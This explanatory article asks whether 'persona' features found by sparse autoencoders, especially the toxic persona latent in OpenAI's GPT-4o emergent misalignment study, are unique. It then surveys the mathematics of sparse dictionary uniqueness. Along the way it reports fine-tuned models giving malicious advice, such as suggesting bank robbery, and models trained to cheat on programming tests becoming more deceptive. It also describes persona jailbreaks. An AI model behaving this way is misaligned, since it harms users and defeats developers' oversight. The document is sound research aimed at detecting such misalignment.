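# Are the persona features found by sparse autoencoders unique, or artifacts of the method?

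## How a sparse autoencoder finds a persona feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few parts from a very long list. Many of these parts have a meaning that people can recognize. For example, one might be active only on legal contracts and another only on mocking film reviews. A few seem to correspond to a kind of character that the model can simulate, and researchers call these persona features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes the best-known example, a "toxic persona" feature in the chat model GPT-4o. The feature became more active when the team fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small dataset) to give bad advice, and artificially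 increasing the feature's activity made the model give malicious answers.

Developers would like to use persona features as an alarm during training. How far they can rely on one depends on whether it is part of GPT-4o, so that any competent analysis would find it, or comes from one of many equally good ways to divide up the same activity. In the second case, another SAE started from different random weights would divide the activity differently. Statisticians call a decomposition identifiable if the data allow only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the parts. Researchers know much more about the identifiability of SAE features in general than about that of persona features in particular.

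### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is the activation vector that an SAE takes as input.

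Single coordinates of the vector rarely have a clear meaning, so interpretability researchers use the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space, meaning a fixed pattern across all the coordinates. Under this hypothesis, how far the activation extends along the direction measures how much of the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single direction in a middle layer was enough to control a text's sentiment, or whether a model refused a request.

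A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but language models seem to represent far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents concepts as directions that are only nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces have room for many such directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite), and for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions its magnitude is typically about 0.016. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at any one token. But because there are more unknown directions than coordinates, recovering the concepts is possible only by assuming that few are present at a time.

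### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector x into m numbers, where m is usually much larger than n:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

E is a matrix with one row for each of the m units, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit is a latent, and it fires on a token when its entry in z is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

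x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction that latent i adds to the sum, normally with length one. The dictionary is the full set of m decoder directions.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small. On its own that goal would be useless, because with more latents than coordinates an SAE can rebuild every activation perfectly in endlessly many ways. Training therefore also has to limit how many latents fire. The older method adds a so-called L1 penalty on the size of the activations:

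loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

A larger λ leaves fewer latents active, but it also shrinks the activations of those that remain, which makes the reconstruction worse than it needs to be. With TopK, the encoder instead keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises little besides the reconstruction error, which avoids the shrinkage. TopK also lets the researcher choose the sparsity level directly, whereas with L1 it has to be measured afterwards as L0, the average number of active latents per token.

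Neither loss measures meaning. Training rewards an accurate sum with few terms, and people assign concepts to the latents later, based on the texts that activate them. A latent is a unit in the SAE, and a feature is the concept that someone takes it to stand for, though much of the literature, including the OpenAI paper, uses the two words interchangeably.

### The GPT-4o experiment

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to explain emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues had discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Wang and colleagues released their follow-up in June 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They repeated the insecure-code result and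 added eight fields of advice: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers.

Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any one field was enough to produce the effect. OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives the example of a user who wants ten ideas for making money quickly. The ordinary GPT-4o began its list with freelancing and selling valuables, while the version fine-tuned on wrong car-maintenance advice began with robbing a bank. The team measured such behaviour with a misalignment score, the share of answers to 44 test questions that a grader model rated 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of malice.

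The team trained the SAE on activations from the GPT-4o base model, the version that precedes any chat training, as it processed ordinary pre-training documents. The SAE's training data therefore did not include the bad advice. The team chose the base model because they hypothesised that the representations that matter for generalisation form during pre-training. The SAE took its input from the residual stream at the middle layer. It had 2.1 million latents, and TopK kept k = 64 of them on each token, about 0.003% of the dictionary. Training made one pass over roughly 136 billion tokens. To revive latents that had not fired for 10 million tokens, the team added a small loss term that trained up to 512 inactive latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

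The researchers used this fixed SAE to compare models before and after fine-tuning, a technique called model diffing. They ran the test questions through the original GPT-4o and a fine-tuned copy, averaged each latent's activation over the tokens (excluding the system message), and subtracted the original's average from the copy's. They ranked the latents by this difference, so latent #10 has the tenth-largest rise. To get a single ranking, they averaged over nine misaligned models, eight with obviously wrong advice in their training data and one with insecure code. They kept the top 1,000 latents for the next step.

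Next came steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model writes. The researchers steered the original GPT-4o towards each candidate direction and the misaligned models away from it, using the strongest push that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They looked for latents that raised the misalignment score in the original model and lowered it in the misaligned ones. Interpretation came last. For the latents with the strongest effects, the team read the documents that activated them most and listed the output tokens whose vectors lay closest to the decoder direction. These are the ten strongest, in order of their effect:

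| Latent | Label | Typical text | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | toxic persona | toxic speech, dysfunctional relationships | 58 |
| #89 | sarcastic advice | satire in the form of reckless advice | 73 |
| #31 | sarcasm/satire | mocking tone in reported speech | 45 |
| #55 | sarcasm in fiction | fan fiction, comic banter | 47 |
| #340 | "what not to do" | common sense turned upside down | 795 |
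| #274 | conflict in fiction | fan fiction from many franchises | outside top 1,000 |
| #401 | miscellaneous fiction | text of mixed genres | 573 |
| #249 | understatement | events played down in stories | 322 |
| #269 | scathing review | hostile reviews | 316 |
| #573 | first-person narrative | reflective prose and dialogue | outside top 1,000 |

The last column shows the result of repeating the ranking on prompts from the fine-tuning datasets, since an auditor who does not yet know what has gone wrong would have no test questions to rank latents by. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents stayed in the top 100. Two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000, so this procedure would not have selected them for steering.

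Wang and colleagues use the word "persona" for four of the ten latents. They read #10 as a simulated character with consistent traits, and they group #89, #31 and #55 as sarcastic personas, whose directions are similar but not identical. Several of the ten are not personas in any plain sense, and they seem to have found no clear concept for #401, judging by its label.

### The evidence on latent #10

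The label "toxic persona" is based partly on reading the text that activates latent #10. In web text, the latent fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable speakers. OpenAI's published examples include German airmen in the Second World War laughing about an attack on a crowded market square, a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction, and a man with a four-step system for seducing women. In chat logs, the latent fires on requests for offensive material and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The tokens with the highest activation are often unremarkable in themselves, so the latent appears to respond to the character of a whole passage.

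The researchers also tested the label quantitatively. They collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had a model mark the prompts that describe a transgressive character for the assistant to adopt. They then measured how well the peak activation of latent #10 distinguished these persona jailbreaks from other prompts. Against ordinary instructions the AUROC was 0.96, meaning that in 96% of random pairs of a persona jailbreak and an ordinary instruction, the jailbreak had the higher activation. Against other kinds of jailbreak it was 0.93. This second result is stronger evidence for the label, because a latent that merely responded to attempts at rule-breaking should not separate one kind of jailbreak from another so well.

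Even so, the latent could have been named differently. OpenAI's plain-language account calls it "misaligned persona", and the tokens closest to its direction include "killing" and "assault" but also "allot" and "/car". Some evidence from outside the SAE supports the persona reading. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, the model's written reasoning sometimes referred to an alternative character such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona. Because this was a different model under a different kind of training, the result supports the general idea of personas more than the persona reading of this latent.

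Among the 1,000 candidates, #10 had the strongest effect under steering. Steering the original GPT-4o along its direction produced misaligned answers like a comic villain's, and stronger steering raised the misalignment score. In an answer about designing a religion, the steered model recommended control over others and ritual sacrifice. Steering in the opposite direction almost eliminated misalignment in the model fine-tuned on insecure code but left some in the one fine-tuned on bad legal advice. OpenAI concedes that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument", since steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes produces incoherent or truncated answers.

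The kind of misbehaviour also depended on the latent. Steering with #10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with #31, the sarcasm and satire latent, did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent, so fine-tuning GPT-4o does more than strengthen direction #10.

Across the synthetic advice and code datasets, the average rise in latent #10's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The activation rose when as little as 5% of the training data was wrong, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score began to rise only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong.

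Latent #10 tracks misalignment less closely in models trained on other datasets. GPT-4o models fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% for misalignment, yet latent #10 was more active in them than in the control models. They were also more deceptive on other tests, so the latent may reflect a problem that the score didn't measure. Some models fine-tuned on human-written answers gave misaligned, half-coherent replies with little activity in latent #10. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is a separate phenomenon. They may be right, but the perfect separation still holds for only one family of datasets.

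The team proposes that bad advice about cars strengthens such a direction because pre-training leaves the model with many personas, and strengthening a bad one makes wrong answers more probable, which the fine-tuning rewards. They tested part of this by steering the original model along #10, with no other change. This lowered its prediction loss on every wrong-advice dataset and raised it on almost every correct one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports a compatible finding, that a general form of misalignment achieves lower loss than a narrow one and withstands perturbation better.

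*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) offers another explanation, which does not require the strengthened features to form a character. It proposes that because feature directions overlap, training that strengthens one feature can also strengthen its neighbours. In models from three open families, SAE features tied to the harmful training data lay closer to features of harmful behaviour than features from harmless data did. Removing the training samples nearest to toxic features cut misalignment by 34.5%. The GPT-4o results do not clearly favour either this explanation or the one based on characters.

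Fine-tuning weakened some latents as well. In December 2025 OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most. The latent with the largest fall, #-1, is more active than any other in the dictionary on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Only steering towards this latent brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. OpenAI named it the "assistant persona". Steering towards many of the latents in this group could realign a misaligned model, but steering away from them did little to misalign the original. The toxic and sarcastic latents could be used both to misalign the original model and to realign a misaligned one.

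Both of these persona features come from the same SAE. The paper's appendix on SAE training gives one set of settings, and Wang and colleagues report no second seed, dictionary size or sparsity level for comparison. The December study reused the same 2.1 million latents. The researchers did repeat their experiments across three seeds for each fine-tuned model, nine subject areas, and obvious and subtle errors. They call their approach "notably robust" in surfacing the relevant latents across experimental settings of that kind. The dictionary stayed the same throughout, so latent #10 was always among the candidates. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that similar categories of feature also rise in four open-weight models, though a similar category is a much looser match than the same direction.

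### Three meanings of "real"

Calling the toxic persona a real feature could mean that it reappears when SAE training is repeated. Researchers could test this by training a new SAE on the same activations with a different seed and looking for a close match to latent #10. Given enough computing power, this is the easiest sense of "real" to test, but the GPT-4o study provides no evidence on it.

The question could also be whether the latent matches a factor that generated the activations. Suppose GPT-4o builds its middle-layer vector by adding up separate factors, one of which is "the speaker is a toxic character". The latent is real in this sense if it points in the same direction as that factor. Nobody has an independent list of GPT-4o's factors to check against, so the evidence is indirect. The latent fires on persona jailbreaks, as a true match would, but so would a latent that blends several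 factors that tend to occur together in such prompts.

The question could also be whether the model uses the feature to produce behaviour. Steering provides evidence on this, and it is the best evidence for latent #10. But even if artificially pushing the model along a direction changes its answers, the model may not rely on that direction without the push.

A toy model shows that a feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Its activations have three coordinates. The first represents toxicity, the second represents sarcasm, and the third is positive when the text is inside quotation marks. Later layers produce harmful replies in proportion to the first coordinate, and the other two have no effect. In the training text, toxicity and sarcasm always occur together with equal strength, and only other, harmless tokens appear inside quotation marks. We train an SAE on these activations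 with two latents and k = 1, omitting the offsets for simplicity.

Only one pair of directions rebuilds these activations exactly, so every successful run returns it. One latent points along (0.71, 0.71, 0). It is reproducible, but it merges toxicity and sarcasm instead of matching either one. Steering along it still causes harmful replies because doing so increases the toxicity coordinate. A researcher would find that its top examples are both toxic and sarcastic, and might well call the latent a persona. The other latent points along (0, 0, 1). It is also reproducible and matches a true factor exactly, but steering with it doesn't affect harm because no later part of the model uses that coordinate.

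A latent can pass a steering test even if another training run would not find it. Suppose we remove quotation marks from the example, let toxicity and sarcasm vary independently, and allow both latents to be active at once (k = 2). One run might return the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another might return (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), which rebuild every activation equally well. For example, toxicity of strength 1 is 2.86 × (0.8, −0.6) + 2.14 × (−0.6, 0.8). Steering the model along (0.8, −0.6) makes its replies more harmful, so that latent would pass the test, even though it matches neither factor and the next run may not find it. An L1 penalty would favour the true pair here, because its latent activations sum to 1, while those of the other pair sum to 5. TopK, the method used for the GPT-4o dictionary, limits only the number of active latents, so it does not favour either pair.

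## When mathematics guarantees a unique sparse decomposition

In the last example, the SAE had two latents and k = 2, so both latents could fire on every token and the sparsity limit excluded nothing. When the limit does exclude something, mathematicians can often prove that only one decomposition exists. Most of their theorems predate SAEs for language models and come from signal processing, where engineers write images and sounds as sums of a few standard patterns. The theorems cover dictionaries in general, not persona features in particular.

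### Two questions about uniqueness

If we leave out the offset b and the reconstruction error for now, an activation vector is

x = Dz

D is the matrix whose m columns are the decoder directions d₁, …, dₘ, and z is the code, the list of latent activations. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero, and its support is the set of latents with non-zero entries. Because m is larger than n, the solution for each x can be unique only if z is required to be sparse.

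If the dictionary is already known, the question is whether x has only one k-sparse code. For latent #10, this means whether the toxic persona latent has to be active on a particular token, or whether other latents in the same dictionary could account for the activation equally well. If only the activations are known, the harder question is whether a different dictionary could also reconstruct them all with k-sparse codes. The answer determines whether a second training run could succeed without finding the toxic persona direction again.

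No amount of data can settle the order and scale of the directions. If we exchange two columns of D and exchange the same two entries in every code, each product Dz stays the same. It also stays the same if we double the length of a column and halve that latent's activation. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, write both changes as one identity:

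Dz = (DS⁻¹Pᵀ)(PSz)

P is any matrix that reorders entries, and S is any diagonal matrix that rescales them by nonzero factors. SAEs fix the scale by giving every direction length one, and ReLU fixes the sign because it allows no negative activations. The order remains arbitrary, so latent 500 in one run may correspond to latent 90,000 in another. Researchers who compare two SAEs therefore have to match the latents by direction first. In the theorems below, "unique" means unique up to order and scale.

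### Spark

An activation can have more than one code when the dictionary's directions are linearly dependent, meaning that some multiples of them, not all zero, add up to zero. Donoho and Elad introduced the word "spark" in 2003 for the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of columns in a matrix. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, use it to prove the central result about known dictionaries, that no activation has two different k-sparse codes if spark(D) > 2k.

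The proof takes a few lines. Suppose z and z′ are both k-sparse and rebuild the same activation. Then

D(z − z′) = Dz − Dz′ = 0

The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If it had any, a sum of 2k or fewer columns, weighted by those entries, would equal zero. That is impossible when the spark is larger than 2k, so z and z′ are the same code.

We can see the guarantee fail in a plane with three directions: d₁ = (1, 0) for toxicity, d₂ = (0, 1) for sarcasm, and d₃ = (0.71, 0.71) for a mocking villain. No two of them lie on one line, but d₁ + d₂ = 1.41d₃, so the spark is 3. This is enough for k = 1. For k = 2 the spark would have to be above 4, and the activation (2, 1) shows what goes wrong:

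(2, 1) = 2d₁ + 1d₂ = 1d₁ + 1.41d₃

Both codes have two active latents and rebuild the activation exactly. In one, the toxicity latent is active, the sarcasm latent is weakly active, and the villain latent is inactive. In the other, the villain latent is active and the sarcasm latent is inactive. An L1 penalty would favor the code with the villain because its activations sum to 2.41 instead of 3, but this preference comes from the penalty and is not evidence of how the model built the vector.

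In n dimensions any n + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1. Bruckstein and colleagues note that directions drawn at random reach this maximum with probability one, and then every code with up to n/2 active latents is unique. But calculating the spark of a particular dictionary means searching through subsets of its columns. This problem is NP-hard, so nobody has an efficient general method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

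### Coherence and restricted isometry

Mutual coherence is much easier to calculate. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two columns, written μ, and it gives a lower limit on the spark:

spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ

To see why, suppose that p columns of length one are linearly dependent, and take the column with the largest weight. The other p − 1 columns have to cancel it completely. Each overlaps with it by at most μ and has no larger weight, so together they can cancel at most a share (p − 1)μ of it. This share has to be at least 1, which gives p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. A k-sparse code is therefore unique whenever

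k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Under the same condition, Bruckstein and colleagues prove that two practical methods find the unique code. One minimises the sum of the absolute activations, as an L1 penalty encourages an SAE to do. The other greedily adds one direction at a time.

Coherence is convenient but gives a weak guarantee, because it depends only on the pair of directions in the dictionary that overlap most. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are enough to reduce the guarantee to k = 1, even if all the other directions are nearly perpendicular. In a dictionary much larger than n, some pair must overlap by roughly 1/√n or more, so the coherence guarantee covers at most about √n/2 active latents, while the spark guarantee can cover up to about n/2.

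Neither exact test deals well with errors, and an SAE always leaves some. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are linearly independent, so the spark condition permits both. But exchanging one for the other moves an activation of length 1 by only 0.14, and a reconstruction error of that size could hide the exchange. The restricted isometry property (RIP) rules this out. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, state it in the notation of SAEs:

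(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The inequality must hold for every sparse z, so that D approximately preserves the length of each one. To compare two k-sparse codes, we need it to hold for 2k-sparse vectors, because the difference between the codes can have up to 2k nonzero entries. If δ is below 1 and the two codes reconstruct activations that differ by at most ε, the codes can differ by at most ε/√(1 − δ), so a small error in the activation causes only a limited error in the code.

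RIP is as hard to check as the spark because its inequality must hold for every possible support. Nelson and colleagues therefore use an approximate version that must hold only for the supports that occur in the data, and measure it on trained SAEs.

### When the data determine the dictionary

All of this assumes that we know D. If we don't, the activations can still determine it, provided that the factors occur in enough different combinations. Suppose that toxicity, sarcasm and quotation marks have independent directions in a three-dimensional space, and that exactly two of them are present on every token. The activations of tokens that share the same pair of factors then lie in one plane through the origin, so the three pairs give three planes. With enough tokens in each plane, we can find the planes without knowing any of the directions. The two planes that involve toxicity intersect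 in a line, which is the toxicity direction.

If we now remove all the tokens that combine toxicity with quotation marks, toxicity occurs only together with sarcasm, and only one plane contains it. Many directions in that plane could be paired with sarcasm to describe the tokens equally well, and more tokens of the same kind would not help us identify the right one. The same problem would arise for a toxic character that appeared only in sarcastic text.

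Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, turned this geometry into a theorem. Their result requires the spark condition and at least k + 1 samples for every possible support of k latents. Any k vectors fit into some k-dimensional subspace, so only an additional one in the same subspace indicates that they share a support. The samples also have to be varied enough that this never happens by coincidence: k + 1 samples with the same support must fill k dimensions, and k + 1 samples with different supports must fill k + 1. The total is

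N = (k + 1) · C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of m. For three directions taken two at a time, this makes nine samples.

The 2006 theorem covers only rival dictionaries that satisfy similar conditions, and someone with a trained SAE can rarely confirm that its dictionary does. Hillar and Sommer removed this restriction, so any dictionary that rebuilds the samples with k-sparse codes has to be the true one. They construct k · C(m, k) samples for each support. A rival dictionary has only C(m, k) supports, so at least k samples that share a support in the true dictionary must also share one in the rival. Those k samples span the same subspace in both. Once all the subspaces match, their intersections give the individual directions, as in the example with the planes. The construction takes k · C(m, k)² samples in total, or 18 for the three directions. If the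 samples are random instead, k + 1 for each support are again enough, with probability one.

Real activations are noisy and only approximately sparse. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the theory to this case. If another dictionary reconstructs every sample to within a small enough error ε, its directions match the true ones to within a constant times ε. The constant depends on the dictionary and the samples, and it can be large when the subspaces meet at small angles.

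They also showed that the data need not contain every support. It is enough that every direction occurs in the same number of supports and that the supports containing a given direction have only that direction in common. For example, if 100 directions form a ten-by-ten square, the rows and columns can be the supports, with k = 10. Each direction is then in exactly two supports, its row and its column, which have no other direction in common. These twenty supports are enough, out of about 17 trillion possible sets of ten directions.

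The same theorem applies when researchers guess the wrong dictionary size, as SAE researchers probably always do. A dictionary with too few directions cannot rebuild the samples this accurately, while one with too many can, but the theorem then guarantees only a partial match to the true dictionary. In the ten-by-ten example, a dictionary with 110 directions must still contain close matches to at least 90 of the true 100, but with 200 directions the theorem doesn't guarantee any matches.

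*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares dictionaries that differ in both size and sparsity. Suppose the model builds its activations exactly from M directions, with at most K active at a time. Under the paper's conditions, no other dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly while always using fewer than K latents. A smaller dictionary can rebuild them all only if it sometimes uses at least 2K latents. In the paper's informal example, a vocabulary replaces "sidewalk" and "tree" with one word, "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, a speaker would then need another word, such as "nosidewalk", so the vocabulary would be no smaller than before. The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries that use K or more latents, which matter in practice because an SAE can have more than M latents.

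Peng and colleagues' result requires the lower half of RIP and a strong assumption about how varied the data are. Every set of K features must occur together, in so many different proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces could contain the resulting vectors. A finite set of training tokens can never satisfy this for K above 1, since finitely many points lie on finitely many lines. The assumption therefore has to hold over all the model's possible inputs. Even then, it is doubtful for language, because some sets of 64 concepts could hardly appear together in any text. Peng and colleagues build on the result to prove a theorem about SAEs too small to hold every feature, which is relevant to feature splitting.

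### Why training may miss a unique optimum

The theorems so far describe dictionaries that already reconstruct the data with sparse codes, but they don't show how to find one. Searching directly for the dictionary that gives the fewest non-zero activations is intractable, so researchers minimize the sum of the activations' absolute values instead. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2010) asked whether the true dictionary is a local minimum of this sum, meaning that any small change to its directions makes the sum larger.

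They proved that it is, with high probability, if the dictionary is a basis (it has exactly as many directions as coordinates) and its directions do not overlap too much. The result requires a constant times m log m samples, where earlier theorems needed combinatorially many. It assumes the codes follow a random model in which many samples may not be sparse at all, whereas the earlier theorems required every sample to be exactly sparse. For dictionaries larger than a basis, *On the Local Correctness of ℓ1-minimization for Dictionary Learning* (Geng, Wang and Wright, 2011) proved a similar local result with on the order of m³k samples.

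*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) analyzes squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is closer to the loss of an L1-trained SAE. Even with noise and a limited share of outliers, this loss still has a local minimum near the true dictionary, at a distance that shrinks as the noise and the penalty decrease. But the result requires about nm³ samples and stricter limits on how much the directions overlap.

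The loss can have a local minimum near the true dictionary and others elsewhere. The symmetries alone show that it is not shaped like a single bowl. If D is optimal, D with its first two columns exchanged is optimal too, but the average of the two has two identical columns that blend both directions, and it generally reconstructs the data less well. Training starts from random weights and gradually lowers the loss, so the minimum it reaches can depend on the seed. Gribonval and Schnass say their result guarantees recovery only from good initial conditions. In experiments with two directions in a plane, they usually found no false minima, but they did not prove that this holds in higher dimensions.

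Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true directions were known. They drew 100 random directions in 80 dimensions and made 100,000 samples, each the sum of five directions with positive weights. A random dictionary like this satisfies the spark condition with probability close to one. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs with the correct number of latents and the correct k, and matched the learned directions to the true ones. The average cosine similarity was only 0.479. Two SAEs trained with different seeds matched each other slightly better, at 0.572.

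Part of the reason could be a shortage of data. The theorem of Aharon and colleagues would require about 450 million samples at this size, and some directions were much rarer than others. But a modified SAE, trained on the same data with a different objective, reached 0.814 and had less than a third of the reconstruction error. The ordinary SAEs had therefore stopped at solutions clearly worse than the best available. When a persona feature differs between two seeds, the difference does not by itself show that the model's activations have several equally good decompositions, because training may have missed the best one.

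The encoder is a further obstacle, because the theorems allow any k-sparse code, however difficult it is to compute, but an SAE has to compute the code with one matrix multiplication followed by ReLU or TopK. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the widths that different decoders need. A single linear map that reads out every combination of active features needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features, while sparse optimisation can succeed with a width roughly proportional to the number itself. For 64 active features the square is 4,096, a typical width for a language model. An SAE encoder can do somewhat better than a linear map because it discards small values, but it is much simpler than the optimisation methods in the theorems.

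### The numbers for a realistic SAE

The size of GPT-4o's activation vectors is not public, so this calculation uses a plausible open-model setup with n = 4,096 dimensions, m = 131,072 latents and k = 64. The figures follow from the published formulas but are not published results.

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the coherence of any dictionary of a given size:

μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))) = √(126,976 / (4,096 × 131,071)) ≈ 0.0154

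Even for a dictionary that reached this limit, the coherence guarantee would require k < ½(1 + 65.02) = 33.01, so it would hold only up to k = 33, about half of what the SAE uses. For random directions, the largest cosine similarity among the 8.6 billion pairs should be around 0.10, which would lower the maximum to k = 5.

The spark condition allows far more active latents. A generic dictionary of this size has a spark of 4,097, which makes every code with up to 2,048 active latents unique, well above k = 64. The coherence result alone therefore gives no reason to think that codes with 64 active latents are ambiguous. However, training does not draw directions at random, and confirming that a trained dictionary meets the spark condition would require ruling out linear dependence in each of about 10⁴³⁹ sets of 128 columns.

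RIP also looks attainable for a random dictionary. Hillar and Sommer quote the standard requirement from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements: n must be at least a constant times k log(m/k). Here k log(m/k) is about 488, so 4,096 dimensions are enough if the constant is no larger than 8.

The theorems about an unknown dictionary are much further out of reach. The number of possible supports is

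C(131,072, 64) ≈ 10²³⁸

OpenAI trained the GPT-4o dictionary on 136 billion tokens, or about 10¹¹. Even if every token had a different support, that many tokens would cover fewer than one in 10²²⁶ of the possibilities. The GPT-4o dictionary itself, with 2.1 million latents and the same k, has about 10³¹⁵ possible supports.

| Guarantee | Requirement | Value at this size |
|---|---|---|
| Unique code, from coherence | k < ½(1 + 1/μ) | k = 33 at best |
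| Unique code, from spark | spark above 128 | 4,097 if the dictionary is generic |
| Unique dictionary, no noise (Aharon and colleagues) | (k + 1) · C(m, k) samples | about 10²⁴⁰ |
| Unique dictionary, with noise (Garfinkle and Hillar) | m(k − 1) · C(m, k) + m samples | about 10²⁴⁵ |
| Local minimum of the L1 sum (Geng and colleagues) | on the order of m³k samples | about 10¹⁷, times an unknown constant |

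The local result comes closest, but it still requires roughly a million times more tokens than OpenAI used, unless the unknown constant is very small. For a basis with 4,096 directions, Gribonval and Schnass's formula gives only about 34,000 samples times a constant, so an SAE with no more latents than dimensions would have ample data. But such an SAE would lack the large dictionary that superposition seems to require.

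The total of 10²⁴⁵ is so large because each support needs many samples, not because the method with rows and columns needs many different supports. We can arrange the 131,072 latents in 32 squares of 64 by 64, and using every row and column then gives all 4,096 supports the method needs. Each support needs so many samples because Garfinkle and Hillar have to exclude, in their proof, every way in which a rival dictionary could distribute the samples over its own 10²³⁸ supports. A real rival would probably use only a tiny fraction of those supports.

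### What follows when a condition fails

For the codes of a known dictionary, the spark condition is necessary as well as sufficient if code entries may have either sign. When 2k or fewer columns combine to zero, moving half of the terms to the other side gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation. The conditions for a unique dictionary are only known to be sufficient, so an SAE that fails them may still have found the only good dictionary. Garfinkle and Hillar make this point about their own theorems and give an example. Their dictionary has six directions in five dimensions, the coordinate directions e₁ to e₅ and e₁ + e₃ + e₅. Four of these are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails for k = 2, but samples from six pairs of directions are enough to determine the whole dictionary. Some codes remain ambiguous although the dictionary is unique, so a second training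 run could return the same persona direction and still activate it on different tokens.

The sample counts are probably too pessimistic as well. In simulations with small dictionaries, Garfinkle and Hillar found that recovery became almost certain with a small fraction of the number of samples in their theorem. They also describe a case outside language models where learned features seem close to unique. When researchers train sparse dictionaries on small patches of natural photographs, they repeatedly find the same kind of pattern, a short striped patch with a particular position and orientation. The pattern appears with different algorithms and different sets of photographs, and it resembles the response of cells in the visual cortex. But finding the same kind of feature is a much weaker result than finding the same individual directions in every run.

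## Whether trained sparse autoencoders meet the conditions

The classical theorems assume that every activation is an exact sum of a few fixed directions, that these directions occur in many different combinations, and that some method can find the right code. Nobody can check all of these assumptions in a language model, because its true factors are unknown. Researchers have instead proved theorems about SAEs, tested SAEs on synthetic data, and measured how far SAEs trained on real activations depart from the assumptions. They studied SAE features in general, so any conclusions about persona features are inferences.

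### Agreement between runs

Because the model's real factors are unknown, Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between training runs. Suppose two SAEs with the same settings train independently on unlimited data from the same source. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, after reordering the latents and flipping signs where necessary, the two dictionaries are almost equal and so are the two codes for almost every activation. Agreement is a minimum requirement for finding the real factors, because if two runs return different dictionaries, at most one can be right. But it does not guarantee that either SAE has found them.

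The definition includes the codes because, as in Garfinkle and Hillar's example, they can differ even when the dictionary is perfectly stable. Nelson and colleagues prove this for SAEs with a dictionary that they designed to fail. Its first k directions are perpendicular axes, and two more lie in the plane of the last two axes:

p = (1, κ)/√(1 + κ²) and q = (κ, 1)/√(1 + κ²), with κ between 0 and 1

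Every activation in this plane is a combination of the two axes and also of p and q, just as (2, 1) had two codes in the spark example. So for any encoder that uses this plane, there is another that is equally sparse and accurate but activates different latents.

The example is extreme because all the remaining directions have to lie in the same k-dimensional subspace. For the GPT-4o dictionary, 2.1 million directions would have to lie in a 64-dimensional subspace. The theorem shows that a stable dictionary is not enough, but it does not show that trained SAEs fail in this way. A milder version could arise wherever two small groups of latents span nearly the same plane. That would be a problem for an alarm based on latent #10, because model diffing compares activations and uses the direction only indirectly.

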